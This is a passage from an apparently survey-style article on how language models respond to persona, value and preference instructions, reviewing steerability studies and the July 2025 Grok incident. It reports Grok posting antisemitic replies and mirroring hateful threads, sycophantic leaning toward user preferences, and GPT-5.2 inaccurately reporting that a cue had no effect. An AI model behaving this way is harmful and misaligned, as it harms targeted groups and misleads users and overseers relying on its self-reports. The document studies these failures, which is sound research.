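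For each trait, they estimated a distribution for the probability that the model gives an answer expressing the trait. Let *p* be this distribution with no steering and *q* the distribution after *k* positive statements. Let *p*₊ and *p*₋ be the distributions the model would have if every answer were positive or every answer negative. The steerability index for the positive direction is

γ₊ = [*W*(*p*, *p*₊) − *W*(*q*, *p*₊)] / *W*(*p*₊, *p*₋).

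*W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The index is the distance the model has moved towards the positive extreme, as a share of the distance between the extremes. It is below zero if the model has moved the wrong way. The index for the negative direction is calculated the same way.

The six models, all with at most 14 billion parameters, usually moved in the requested direction. More statements generally moved them further, though the more capable models levelled off sooner. In some cases the effect shrank as statements were added, most clearly for Phi-3-medium. Miehling and colleagues suggest that a long list of principles may resemble a known technique for breaking a model's safety training, and that a model might have learned to resist that technique.

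Models were easier to move in the negative direction. With one statement, Llama 3 8B had an average index of 0.22 for positive steering and 0.56 for negative steering. For Granite 7B, the figures were 0.05 and 0.16.

Part of this gap may come from how the index is built. Suppose a model gives agreeable answers 80% of the time. If we treat each distribution as a single percentage, the index is 0.15 for a rise to 95% and 0.30 for a fall to 50%. The model therefore looks twice as steerable downwards, although the rise covered three quarters of the available room and the fall covered less than half. The index takes the starting point into account, but it divides by the full range, so it doesn't correct for a lack of room.

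### Telling a model which value comes first

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten much more capable models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on dilemmas that set two values against each other. The values were the ten in a standard psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz, including security, power, achievement and benevolence. In one dilemma, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse and must choose between stopping to help and breaking the record.

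The researchers asked each model what the athlete should do. They also asked for its advice in two roles on opposite sides of the conflict, an athlete focused on records and one who puts compassion first. GPT-4o then rated, from 1 to 6, how much each response resembled that of someone who holds a given value as a core principle. A faithful model should score highest on achievement in the role of the record-focused athlete, lowest in the role of the compassionate one, and somewhere between with no role.

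This order held in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, with four ties and three small reversals. The average gap between the two roles was 2.46 points. The result for each combination is an average over many responses, so some individual responses may have gone the wrong way.

In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone whose decisions are "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", then named a value and defined it. The named value ranked first among the ten in all 20 combinations of model and value. GPT-5.2 already ranked security first, and Qwen3-Max already ranked universalism first. In the other 18 combinations, the named value rose to first, including power, which had been ninth for GPT-5.2 and tenth for Qwen3-Max.

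Current models can clearly adopt a value when an instruction is this explicit, even one they would otherwise rank last. But the test is easy in two ways. No real client's profile says that a single principle governs her entire life. The judge, GPT-4o, also scored the text of the response against the same list of values that the instructions came from, so a model told to value power could get a high score by saying that it did, whatever it recommended. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with those of human raters about as well as the humans agreed with one another (average correlations of 0.75 and 0.76), but the humans were also rating how the response sounded.

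Zhang and colleagues think there are limits to this flexibility. When they presented the case for a value and asked for an analysis, the models' attitude to power and conformity stayed slightly negative on average. They interpret this as a gap between complying with a value and endorsing it. A simpler explanation is that the two prompts asked for different things. A model can argue as a power-hungry strategist would and still find the argument unconvincing when asked to assess it.

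### Changing a single sentence

Users are more likely to edit one preference than to replace their whole profile. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reversed the stated preference in a user's profile, for example from favouring A to favouring B, and 94.8% of the responses switched sides.

That figure is probably higher than it would be for a random sample, because the researchers started with responses that already leaned towards the user's preference and so excluded cases where the model had ignored the profile the first time. The responses followed the edit in the right direction, but the questions could be answered without knowing anything about the user, so Wang and colleagues count the leaning itself as a fault, which they call sycophancy.

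Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, point out that a model can pass a directional test just by picking the option that the description names. In one example, the user is choosing between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one. If the profile says that she strongly prefers muted finishes, the model can choose correctly by matching the word "muted". The five open models they tested reliably followed such statements. But when the profile said that the user had no preference, and so named no option to pick, the models' choices in cases like this one often shifted with unrelated facts, such as her attitude to risk.

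A better test would use a preference that neither option mentions. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) include such a test in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B everyday dilemmas, with and without an added cue. In one dilemma, an injured footballer has to decide whether to play in a crucial match, and the cue says that the user would prefer the option that prioritises courage. The model has to work out whether playing or sitting out is the courageous option.

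The researchers used seven kinds of cue, including stated preferences, emotional appeals and claims about surveys, and wrote versions of each favouring either of the two values in a dilemma. Models that had originally chosen against the favoured value switched to it 24.7% of the time, while models that had originally chosen it switched away 3.8% of the time. Some switches in both groups are due to chance, but chance can't easily explain such a large gap. Stated preferences and emotional appeals had the strongest effects. In average choice rates for each combination of model, value and cue, only 0.2% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue.

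This is the best evidence here that a single sentence can affect a model's choices through its meaning. The 75% of choices that stayed the same were not necessarily mistakes. The cue expresses a preference about a moral question, and there may be good reasons to advise the footballer to rest. The label is also debatable, since sitting out a match that everyone wants you to play might take courage too.

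### When models move the wrong way

Blandfort and colleagues got much worse results when the cue favoured a group of people. In one task, the model chose which of two groups to save from death, such as three rich people or five poor ones. In another, it had to guess which of two people a description fitted when the text gave no evidence either way. Adding a cue changed the average choice rate by 15.0 percentage points in the first task and 17.7 points in the second, whereas rerunning the same prompts changed it by less than two. But 17.7% of the significant effects in the first task and 10.5% in the second went against the cue.

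Stated preferences were more reliable than some other cues, such as vague hearsay. In the guessing task, 7.8% of the significant effects of stated preferences were in the wrong direction. However, the wording in that task was "I personally think the answer involves" one of the groups, which is closer to an opinion about the facts than to a preference.

The failure rate varied greatly between models. In the guessing task, 73% of GPT-5.2's significant effects went the wrong way when it answered without reasoning first, and 41% did when it reasoned. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 2% and 0%.

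The researchers also ran a small pilot in which GPT-5.2, without reasoning, helped a hospital decide whom to treat first after a disaster. One group of patients had arrived by private ambulance from a wealthy area and the other on foot from a bus terminal. When the prompt stated no preference, the model chose the ambulance group 53% of the time. This fell to 12% when the prompt said that the chief of emergency medicine preferred to treat the ambulance group first, and to 19% when it said that the chief preferred the bus terminal group. Because both preferences made the model less likely to choose the ambulance group, a researcher who tested only the second would have concluded that the model followed the chief's wishes.

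When a cue backfired, the models' written reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination, which suggests that they overcorrected for what they saw as an attempt to bias them. Refusing to favour wealthy patients is defensible, but a model that only disregarded the chief's preference would have stayed near 53%. The prompt also required a one-letter answer, so the models could not object openly. A preference that resembles discrimination, such as a landlord's preference for tenants without children, might provoke the same reaction, but a preference for quiet hotels is unlikely to.

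These tasks also help with the question that Miehling and colleagues' index left open. Blandfort and colleagues looked separately at cases where a model started with no detectable preference between the groups. It had about as much room to move one way as the other, so a lack of room can't explain a difference between the two directions. The model was still significantly easier to move in one direction in 44% of these cases in the first task and 39% in the second, or 43% and 29% after a correction for the large number of tests.

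Asking the model is a poor way to detect when a cue has backfired. The researchers then asked whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence the decision and, if so, whether it had worked. In 83% of the first-task cases where a cue had backfired on GPT-5.2, the model correctly identified the cue but said it had made no difference.

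## Whether the size of the change matches the size of the edit

A booking agent can respond to an edit in the right direction but too strongly, for example by treating a mild preference as an order. To measure this, researchers need a scale for the behaviour and a target on that scale, but most preferences have neither. The most exact experiments therefore use tasks like rewriting a text, where researchers can measure the result with a formula.

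### Splitting the error into two parts

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) treats a request as a movement from one point to another. Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, both on scales from 0 to 1. The user wants a difficulty of 0.6 and doesn't mention formality, which should therefore stay at 0.4. If the model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.6, it has raised the difficulty too little and also made the text more formal, which the user didn't request.

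Call the source *s*, the target *t* and the output *y*. The requested change is the vector *t* − *s*, the actual change is *y* − *s*, and the error is *t* − *y*. The error has a part that runs along the requested change, *e*∥, and a part at right angles to it, *e*⊥. The two scores are

miscalibration = ‖*e*∥‖ / ‖*t* − *s*‖

side-effect score = ‖*e*⊥‖ / ‖*y* − *s*‖,

where ‖…‖ is the length of a vector. Chang and colleagues call the side-effect score "orthogonality".

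In the example, the requested change is (0.3, 0) and the actual change is (0.2, 0.2), so the error is (0.1, −0.2). The part of the error along the request has length 0.1, which means a third of the requested change is missing and miscalibration is 0.33. The part across the request has length 0.2. Dividing this by the length of the actual change, 0.28, gives a side-effect score of 0.71. The whole error, which Chang and colleagues call the steering error, has length 0.22.

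The miscalibration score doesn't distinguish overshooting from undershooting, so a difficulty of 0.7, which overshoots the target, would also score 0.33. The side-effect score is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes (45 degrees here), so it depends only on direction. An output at (0.32, 0.42) would also score 0.71, though few readers would notice such a small rise in formality.

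The scores also depend on how the researcher scales each attribute. Chang and colleagues set 0 and 1 so that the middle 95% of their texts fell between them. A step of 0.1 is then about one US school grade of reading difficulty or 143 words of length, and the formulas treat the two as equally large. A researcher running a similar test on a booking agent would have to decide how many euros count as equal to one decibel.

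### The rewriting experiment

The experiment used four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each is calculated with a formula. The one for reading difficulty, for example, uses words per sentence and syllables per word. Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from sources including news articles, novels and Reddit posts, and set 32 goals for each, which gave 2,048 requests. Every goal changed three of the four attributes. Rare combinations, such as more formal but shorter, came up as often as common ones.

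The prompts used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier for changes in between. Before scoring, the researchers sorted the requested and actual changes into the same bands, so a model was not penalized for missing an exact number that the prompt didn't give.

Larger models were better at matching the size of the change to the size of the edit. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version of the same model. Side effects hardly improved with model size. The best median was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested change and the actual one. This is only moderately better than a change in a random direction in four dimensions, which would typically score about 0.91. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, against 0.770 for random outputs.

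Some of the side effects follow a pattern. When the prompt asked for a harder text and didn't mention formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make the text more formal as well. Its error was also larger on requests that contradict this association, such as harder but less formal (0.535), than on requests that match it (0.404). Hard texts are often formal, but these formulas allow any combination. A preliminary analysis by Chang and colleagues suggests that the models add associations beyond those in the source texts.

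Counting every change in an unmentioned attribute as an error is strict, since someone who asks for a much longer text probably expects a wider vocabulary too. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Still, a test with a single scale would have missed most of these errors.

### What reduced the error

Chang and colleagues tried several prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. In their standard prompt, they told the model that it "MUST not change anything else". When they removed this instruction and added specific editing suggestions, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. The instruction may have also led the model to make the requested changes too small. Side effects remained severe with every prompt.

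Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several versions and the researcher keeps the one closest to the target, worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1 with one attempt (0.429). Each further doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031. The model can therefore produce better rewrites but rarely does. Selecting them requires a numerical target, which a written preference such as "prefers quiet hotels" doesn't provide.

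The researchers also trained the same model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for smaller steering error. This task was easier, since it covered only reading difficulty and formality, and each request asked for a change to one of them. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on texts not used in training.

| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect score |
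|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the whole error removed most of the miscalibration, but side effects rose slightly, partly because the untrained model had returned the text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which causes no side effects. Training on only one kind of error made the other kind worse.

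Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both attributes at once, which the training had not included. Before training, the side-effect score was 0.114 higher for requests that go against the usual association than for requests that go with it. After training, the gap was 0.005, which they take as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes separately. But the gap closed mainly because scores got worse on requests that go with the association (from 0.216 to 0.322), while scores on requests that go against it barely changed (from 0.330 to 0.317).

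Some of the remaining side effects may come from how the formulas measure text. In one case, the trained model had to make a text less formal and replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted". It also added filler phrases, which raised the average sentence length from 23 words to 33 and the measured reading difficulty from grade 9.9 to 12.6, though many readers would probably not find the new text much harder.

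### Ten words for how much

Even with the bands, a model that takes "slightly" to mean a change of 0.25 would lose points for a reasonable reading of a vague word. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) looked at such words on their own. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, used a software tool to set the percentage of architects' time that went to each of three tasks. It was told that they should spend more time on innovation, with the size of the increase described by one of ten words ranging from "slightly" to "drastically". The study included 6,620 runs, half at temperature zero and half at 0.7.

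At temperature zero, the ten words produced five different median allocations:

| Words | Median share of time for innovation |
|---|---|
| moderately | 45% |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly, dramatically, drastically | 60%, 65% or 70% |

"Dramatically" and "drastically" both gave 70%. The order was roughly as expected, except that "moderately" came below "slightly". Tabach suggests the model may have read "moderately" as a request for restraint. The higher temperature spread the answers out but didn't change the general pattern.

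The result for the four weak words counts against the model less than it seems to. "Slightly" and "marginally" mean almost the same thing, so they should give about the same number. The instruction also left out the current share, and "slightly more" has no definite meaning without it. There were also no runs with a plain request for "more time", so the model may give 50% for any mild request of this kind.

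Most of the runs did state the current share, which ranged from 0% to 89%. Tabach measured how much of the variation in the ranked outputs each factor accounts for on its own. The starting share accounted for 0.782 and the word for 0.079, about a tenth as much. But the output is the final share, which should depend on the starting share. An agent that always added five points for a weak word and 15 for a strong one would be perfectly consistent, and the starting share would still account for most of the variation.

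The differences between words at each starting share are better evidence. At starting shares of 0% and 5%, the stronger words led to allocations about 40 points higher than the weaker ones. The gap was five points at 50% and zero at 75%, where all ten words gave a median of 80%. The model still had 25 points of room at 75%, so it could have raised the share more for "drastically" than for "slightly", but it didn't. For starting shares of 25% or less, the word mattered more than the starting share (0.653 against 0.125), though Tabach chose this cut-off after seeing the results.

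When the share was already 89%, the model sometimes left it unchanged. It always made a small increase for the five weakest words, but it never changed the allocation for "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly", typically explaining that the shares have to add up to 100%. Declining is sensible when there is no room for a large increase, but the model did so inconsistently. Few people would expect "dramatically" and "drastically" to have opposite effects, yet the model declined in 29 of 30 runs for "dramatically" and in only two of 30 for "drastically", where it usually raised the share to about 91%.

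These results come from one model on one artificial task, and every instruction was for an increase. Tabach also chose the order of the words without testing it on people, who might group them much as the model did. A survey of human answers would show which results are errors.

### How strongly a persona holds a value

Benevolence has no natural unit, as time does. Researchers have used graded descriptions of personality for some time. Serapio-García and colleagues, for example, wrote trait prompts with nine levels. Researchers have also tried stronger and weaker wording in film profiles, and instructions that give a shopping agent one of five levels of autonomy. When the response is ordinary prose, the difficulty is measuring how much of the trait it expresses.

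Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, found that asking a model for a rating is unreliable. In an example from Kim and colleagues' slides, the text is "Stealing bread for my father who is going to starve", and different models' ratings of its benevolence ranged from −10 to 10. Models agree more when they only have to say which of two texts supports a value more strongly. The researchers used comparisons of this kind to give each text a strength θ, chosen so that the probability of text *i* ranking above text *j* is

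P(*i* above *j*) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

They did this for about 10,000 texts for each of 32 values and converted the strengths to a scale from −10 to 10. To score a new response, another model ranks it among five of these reference texts, and does this three times with different texts. In a comparison using the ten or so values of Schwartz's theory, models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value in 48% of cases when they gave ratings, and in 29% when the scores came from rankings. This is a clear improvement, but 29% is still a lot for something as basic as the sign of a score.

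The researchers then told ten models to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given value. They used 500 questions and compared each score with the score for the model's usual answer. Scores for Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed a lot in both directions. Scores for Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed much less, particularly when the persona rejected a value.

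One persona strongly rejected the well-being of people close to them and had to choose whether to give money to charity or keep it for a luxury. Grok 4 kept the money. Phi-4 suggested splitting it, which is far from what the description implies. Claude Sonnet 4 openly declined to play such a person. That may well be the right decision, but a benevolence score doesn't show whether a model refused or misjudged how much to change its answer.

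Overall, the models were easier to move up than down, and benevolence and universalism were the hardest values to shift. Miehling and colleagues found the opposite in their smaller models from 2024. The models were asked for different things in the two studies, and taking a haphazard approach to work is more innocent than rejecting the welfare of one's family. The starting point also matters. Models already endorse security strongly, so they mostly moved down on that value.

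The words used to name a value can matter as much as modifiers like "slightly" or "strongly". In one test, the average score for conformity was 7.1 when the persona valued it and still 4.7 when the persona rejected it. When the prompt instead had the persona reject two parts of conformity, one about rules and one about personal relationships, the average fell to −1.7. Naming two things may work as a stronger request than naming one. The model may also be better able to predict what someone who rejects rules would do.

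Real profiles usually contain more than one preference. Kim and colleagues tested prompts that combined five values: one strongly positive, two slightly positive, one slightly negative and one strongly negative. The strongly positive value largely determined the result, while the negative ones mostly moved towards neutral. Conformity could even fall when a persona slightly valued it but strongly valued universalism. If booking agents behave this way, the effect of "slightly prefers quiet hotels" will depend on whether the profile also includes a love of nightlife.

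These results are mainly about order and relative size. Nobody has established what score "slightly values" should produce, so there is no correct score to compare against.

### Setting the strength inside the model

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while generating text, and sets the size of the change with a numerical coefficient instead of vague words. But the same coefficient can have very different effects on different traits and models. Kim and colleagues also tried methods of this kind and found that they gave only limited control.

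Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, dealt with this by measuring the effect of each setting. They trained a small network to push the activations of a frozen model towards a described trait, such as sycophancy. They then had the model answer ten questions at each of 13 strengths, while GPT-4.1 mini scored how strongly the answers expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. This gave a curve *ŝ*(*u*), the expected score at strength *u*, which they forced never to decrease. To get a score of *r*, they used the lowest strength that reaches it:

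*u*(*r*) = min{*u* : *ŝ*(*u*) ≥ *r*}.

On ten new questions, Qwen3-8B averaged sycophancy scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 for targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Across seven traits, the average error for the three models in the study was between 4.7 and 6.2 points, counting only the 56 of 84 targets within the range of the curve. Optimism had just one reachable target in each model. The method could only strengthen a trait, so it couldn't reach a target below the model's usual level. Some errors within the range were also large, such as Llama 3.1 8B's hallucination score of 38.3 for a target of 20.

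The targets are averages over many answers, and a single answer can be far off, which matters for an agent that makes one booking. Jin and colleagues didn't test written descriptions on the same scale, so their results can't show that steering is more accurate than text.

But calibration might help with text too. The travel company could measure how often its agent books quiet hotels when a profile says "slightly prefers", "prefers" or "strongly prefers", then choose the wording that gives a sensible rate. It would have to repeat the measurements whenever the model changed. When Jin and colleagues trained their Qwen controller further, the strength needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. Clients who write their own profiles wouldn't have these measurements, so they would still have to guess how much effect each wording has.

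### Grok in July 2025

An extreme case of apparent overshoot followed a change to a deployed system's instructions. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted multiple antisemitic comments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The xAI team later apologised and blamed an update that introduced "deprecated code", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported.

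The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's longer statement. xAI says that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt, and that it switched the bot off about 16 hours later. The underlying language model had not changed. To find the cause, the company ran "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes part of a system to see what difference it makes, so xAI presumably took lines out of the prompt and ran the bot again.

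The developer Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI identified. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever views a user had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech.

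If this account is right, only part of the failure was an overshoot. Praising Hitler goes far beyond any reasonable reading of a request for bluntness. But a bot that mirrors the tone of a hateful thread is following the line about tone literally. The bot's other principles should have overridden that line, and whoever wrote it probably never considered such a thread.

Early news reports pointed to different edits. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to an update over the preceding weekend. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reported that by July 6, xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported another new instruction, to assume that media viewpoints are biased. *Dual Mechanisms of Value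 Expression*, by Han, Lim and colleagues, uses the "politically incorrect" instruction to illustrate how prompted values can produce exaggerated responses, but that instruction is not one of the three lines xAI named.

Outsiders can't easily settle which explanation is correct. Willison pointed out that the line about offending people does not appear in xAI's published history of system prompts. The statement also gives no figures, such as how often Grok produced extremist replies with and without each line. The weekend edits and the accidental ones may both have contributed.

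A single incident can show that a failure is possible, and this one is a good reason to test a prompt on hostile threads before release. It can't show how common such failures are or how much a model usually changes in response to an edit. People noticed these replies because they were outrageous, and would have overlooked any that became slightly blunter, as intended. Several instructions were also introduced together, so their effects can't be separated using this incident alone.

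The New York Times put questions from a survey of political ideology to Grok and compared its answers over time. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the result. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

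Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so he probably didn't want the leftward shifts. But an instruction to be politically incorrect doesn't specify which way answers on abortion should move. Without a clearer statement of the edit's purpose, it is hard to tell whether those answers were side effects or a reasonable response to vague text.

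## Saying the same thing about a person in different words or forms

A language model's answers can depend on formatting details that carry no meaning. In 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues gave models the same questions in many plausible formats, varying details such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after a label. The largest accuracy gap they found between two formats was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The problem persisted with larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions.

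None of the studies below repeats that test on newer models, so there is no single figure for how much models have improved since. In the closest comparison, Zhou and colleagues swapped the order of two answer options given to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and measured how much a persona shifts the odds between the two answers. Between 3% and 15% of the squared size of these shifts changed with the order, which is modest for small models. Bigger changes of form still affect much stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

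### Six ways to convey one persona

A company can tell a model about a user by passing on her name, stating a fact about her, or including her earlier conversations. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compares six of these persona cues, two of each kind. The names and stated facts appear either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The earlier conversations come either from real people or from language models playing users.

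The ten personas represented users of the model. Each had one attribute, either a gender (female, male or non-binary), a race or ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White) or an age group (18 to 34, 35 to 54, or 55 and over). The names came from North Carolina voter records. A name qualified if 90% of the people with that name had the attribute. No name marks someone as non-binary, so the researchers used names that fit either sex for that persona.

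Every cue had five versions, such as five names or five chat histories. The researchers combined them with 1,666 questions and had seven models answer each combination three times. The models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, plus GPT-4o mini. Counting runs with no persona, this gave 10,530,786 responses. The questions covered eight tasks, including whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for, whether a medical claim is true, and whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong.

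On average, the cues led to similar answers. Rank correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 between pairs of cues and from 0.68 to 0.88 between pairs of models, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of cue. Agreement was closest on salaries, where every correlation was above 0.98, and weakest on medical claims, where correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.90.

Conclusions about differences between groups were much less stable. The researchers tested whether groups got significantly different answers in 24 combinations of a task with gender, race or age. They found significant differences in one combination when names in the system prompt indicated the group, and in 20 when the user's message stated it explicitly. A researcher who used only the names would have concluded that the models treat everyone nearly alike.

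Real chat histories, which Weeber and colleagues consider the most realistic cue, produced significant differences in nine combinations. Any other cue produced the same pattern of differences in only two of the nine. On the Reddit posts and a task about writing on political issues, chat histories often gave higher scores for Black personas and lower scores for White personas, while explicit statements did the opposite.

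### How answers can correlate while conclusions differ

The salary questions show how both results can be true. The models recommended up to $5,000 more for older personas, but only when the prompt stated their age. The correlations still exceeded 0.98 because salaries differ between jobs by far more than $5,000.

The correlation between two cues can be high even when they produce opposite differences between groups. Suppose a model tells men to see a doctor 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time on five questions with either cue. With one cue, it gives women that advice three percentage points more often than men on every question, and with the other, three points less often. The rank correlation between the cues across the ten averages, one for each sex on each question, is 0.94, even though changing the cue reverses which sex gets the advice more often on every question.

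Counts of significant results can also mislead, because two cues with nearly the same effect can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. That can hardly explain a difference between one significant result and 20. The figure for chat histories is less certain, because there were only five per persona and the researchers did not control their topics. Some of the nine differences may come from the subjects of those particular conversations.

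In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared how different cues shifted models' answers. To remove differences between questions, they subtracted the model's average answer to each question without a cue from its average answer with one, then correlated these shifts between cues. Their 14.8 million prompts asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 for medical, salary or legal advice on behalf of Black and White, male and female users in the United States. The cues included names, statements, chat histories and dialect. For dialect, GPT-5 nano rewrote the questions in African American Vernacular English and a native speaker checked the results.

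| Shifts compared, for users of the same race | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Different sets of chat histories | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Chat histories and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The lists of names had little overlap, so the first row suggests that the choice of typical names makes almost no difference. But the form of the cue affected the answers more than the group it pointed to. The shifts for Black and White users given the same kind of cue correlated at 0.98, while the shifts for the same group given different kinds of cue correlated at only 0.66.

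The high correlations may be partly an artefact. Every shift is calculated by subtracting the same no-cue answer, so any chance error in that answer enters all the shifts and makes them look alike. Even if no cue had any effect, the shifts for two lists of names would correlate at nearly 1, because averaging over many names leaves each list with little error of its own, and almost all that remains is the shared error. Dialect has only one version of each question, so its own error isn't reduced by averaging. If that error were as large as the shared error, the dialect shifts would correlate with the name shifts at 1/√2, or about 0.71.

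This artefact can only make cues look more alike, so the low correlations are better evidence than the high ones. The results for chat histories are also averages over many versions, so they would correlate with the results for names at nearly 1 if neither cue affected the answers. The actual correlation is about 0.70, which suggests that the two kinds of cue change answers in different ways.

Direct comparisons between Black and White users avoid the problem. Names and chat histories usually led to little or no average difference between the groups, but dialect and explicit statements often led to a clear one. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others led to less favourable ones.

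### Do a name and a statement carry the same information?

One objection to these studies is that the cues are not different wordings of the same description. A name is only evidence of someone's race or gender, so a model should react less to a name than to an outright statement.

How much less depends on the name. Suppose a model gives result *a* when a prompt states that the user belongs to group A, and result *b* when it states group B. If 90% of people with a certain name belong to A and the rest to B, a model that weighs the possibilities gives 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*. With a name that points equally strongly to B, the difference between the two results is

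(0.9*a* + 0.1*b*) − (0.1*a* + 0.9*b*) = 0.8(*a* − *b*).

A ten-point gap with statements should become an eight-point gap with names, or a smaller one if the model links names to groups less accurately than the voter records do. Uncertainty about the group can therefore explain why names show fewer differences, but not why a gap changes direction, because it shrinks the gap without reversing it.

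Other information in the cue could reverse it. Tonneau and colleagues argue that cues differ in how strongly they signal a group and in the linguistic features that come with them. In one of their examples, the chat history that represents a Black man is about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power, so it also gives the model information about the user's car and interests.

Someone who explicitly states an attribute, for example by writing "I am 60" before asking about a salary, presumably thinks it is relevant. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models interpret such statements as requests to take the attribute into account.

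For most of these questions, however, the attribute should make no difference. Doctors checked that the correct answers to the medical questions did not depend on it, and the salary questions already gave the job, location, education and experience. The gap in answers should therefore be zero whether the attribute is stated or implied by a name. There may be exceptions, as Weeber and colleagues point out that tiredness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack in women, which might justify different advice.

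The form of a description can affect how strong the evidence is, especially for preferences. A client who once complained about noise in a chat has given weaker evidence than one whose profile contains the sentence "prefers quiet hotels", so a good booking agent would react less to the complaint. Before calling a similar difference in a model's responses a failure, a researcher should ask people what they would conclude from each text.

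### When the model plays the person

The same issue arises when a model imitates a persona. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed the prompts in 47 papers and found three common ways to assign the role: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", and a mock interview in which the persona states her gender and ethnicity. They also found three ways to convey the attributes: a name such as "Ms. Garcia", a phrase, or labelled categories as in a form. They tested all nine combinations on five open models, using personas from 15 demographic groups.

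Interviews and names led to fewer stereotypes in the personas' descriptions of themselves and brought survey answers closer to those of the real groups. Lutz and colleagues had expected explicit labels to call up stereotypes, because they may be more closely tied to generalisations about groups in the training data. A simpler possibility is that a name is a weaker cue. If models exaggerate the differences between groups, a weaker cue would improve both results without conveying the person any better. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and OLMo 2 7B did better than Llama 3.3 70B.

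Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, found a similar gap in newer models. They had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 600 questions about personal and work relationships in two ways. In the first, the model answered in English as a "native speaker" of one of 12 other languages. In the second, the model received and answered the question in that language, and the researchers translated the answer into English.

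One question was about a boyfriend who responds to all criticism with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship. When it wrote in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility. Across the study, the native-speaker label led to more positive and friendly words, but less concrete advice and less attention to the other person's feelings. When the models had to choose a type of action, the label made them more likely to favour confrontation over indirect approaches such as mediation or compromise.

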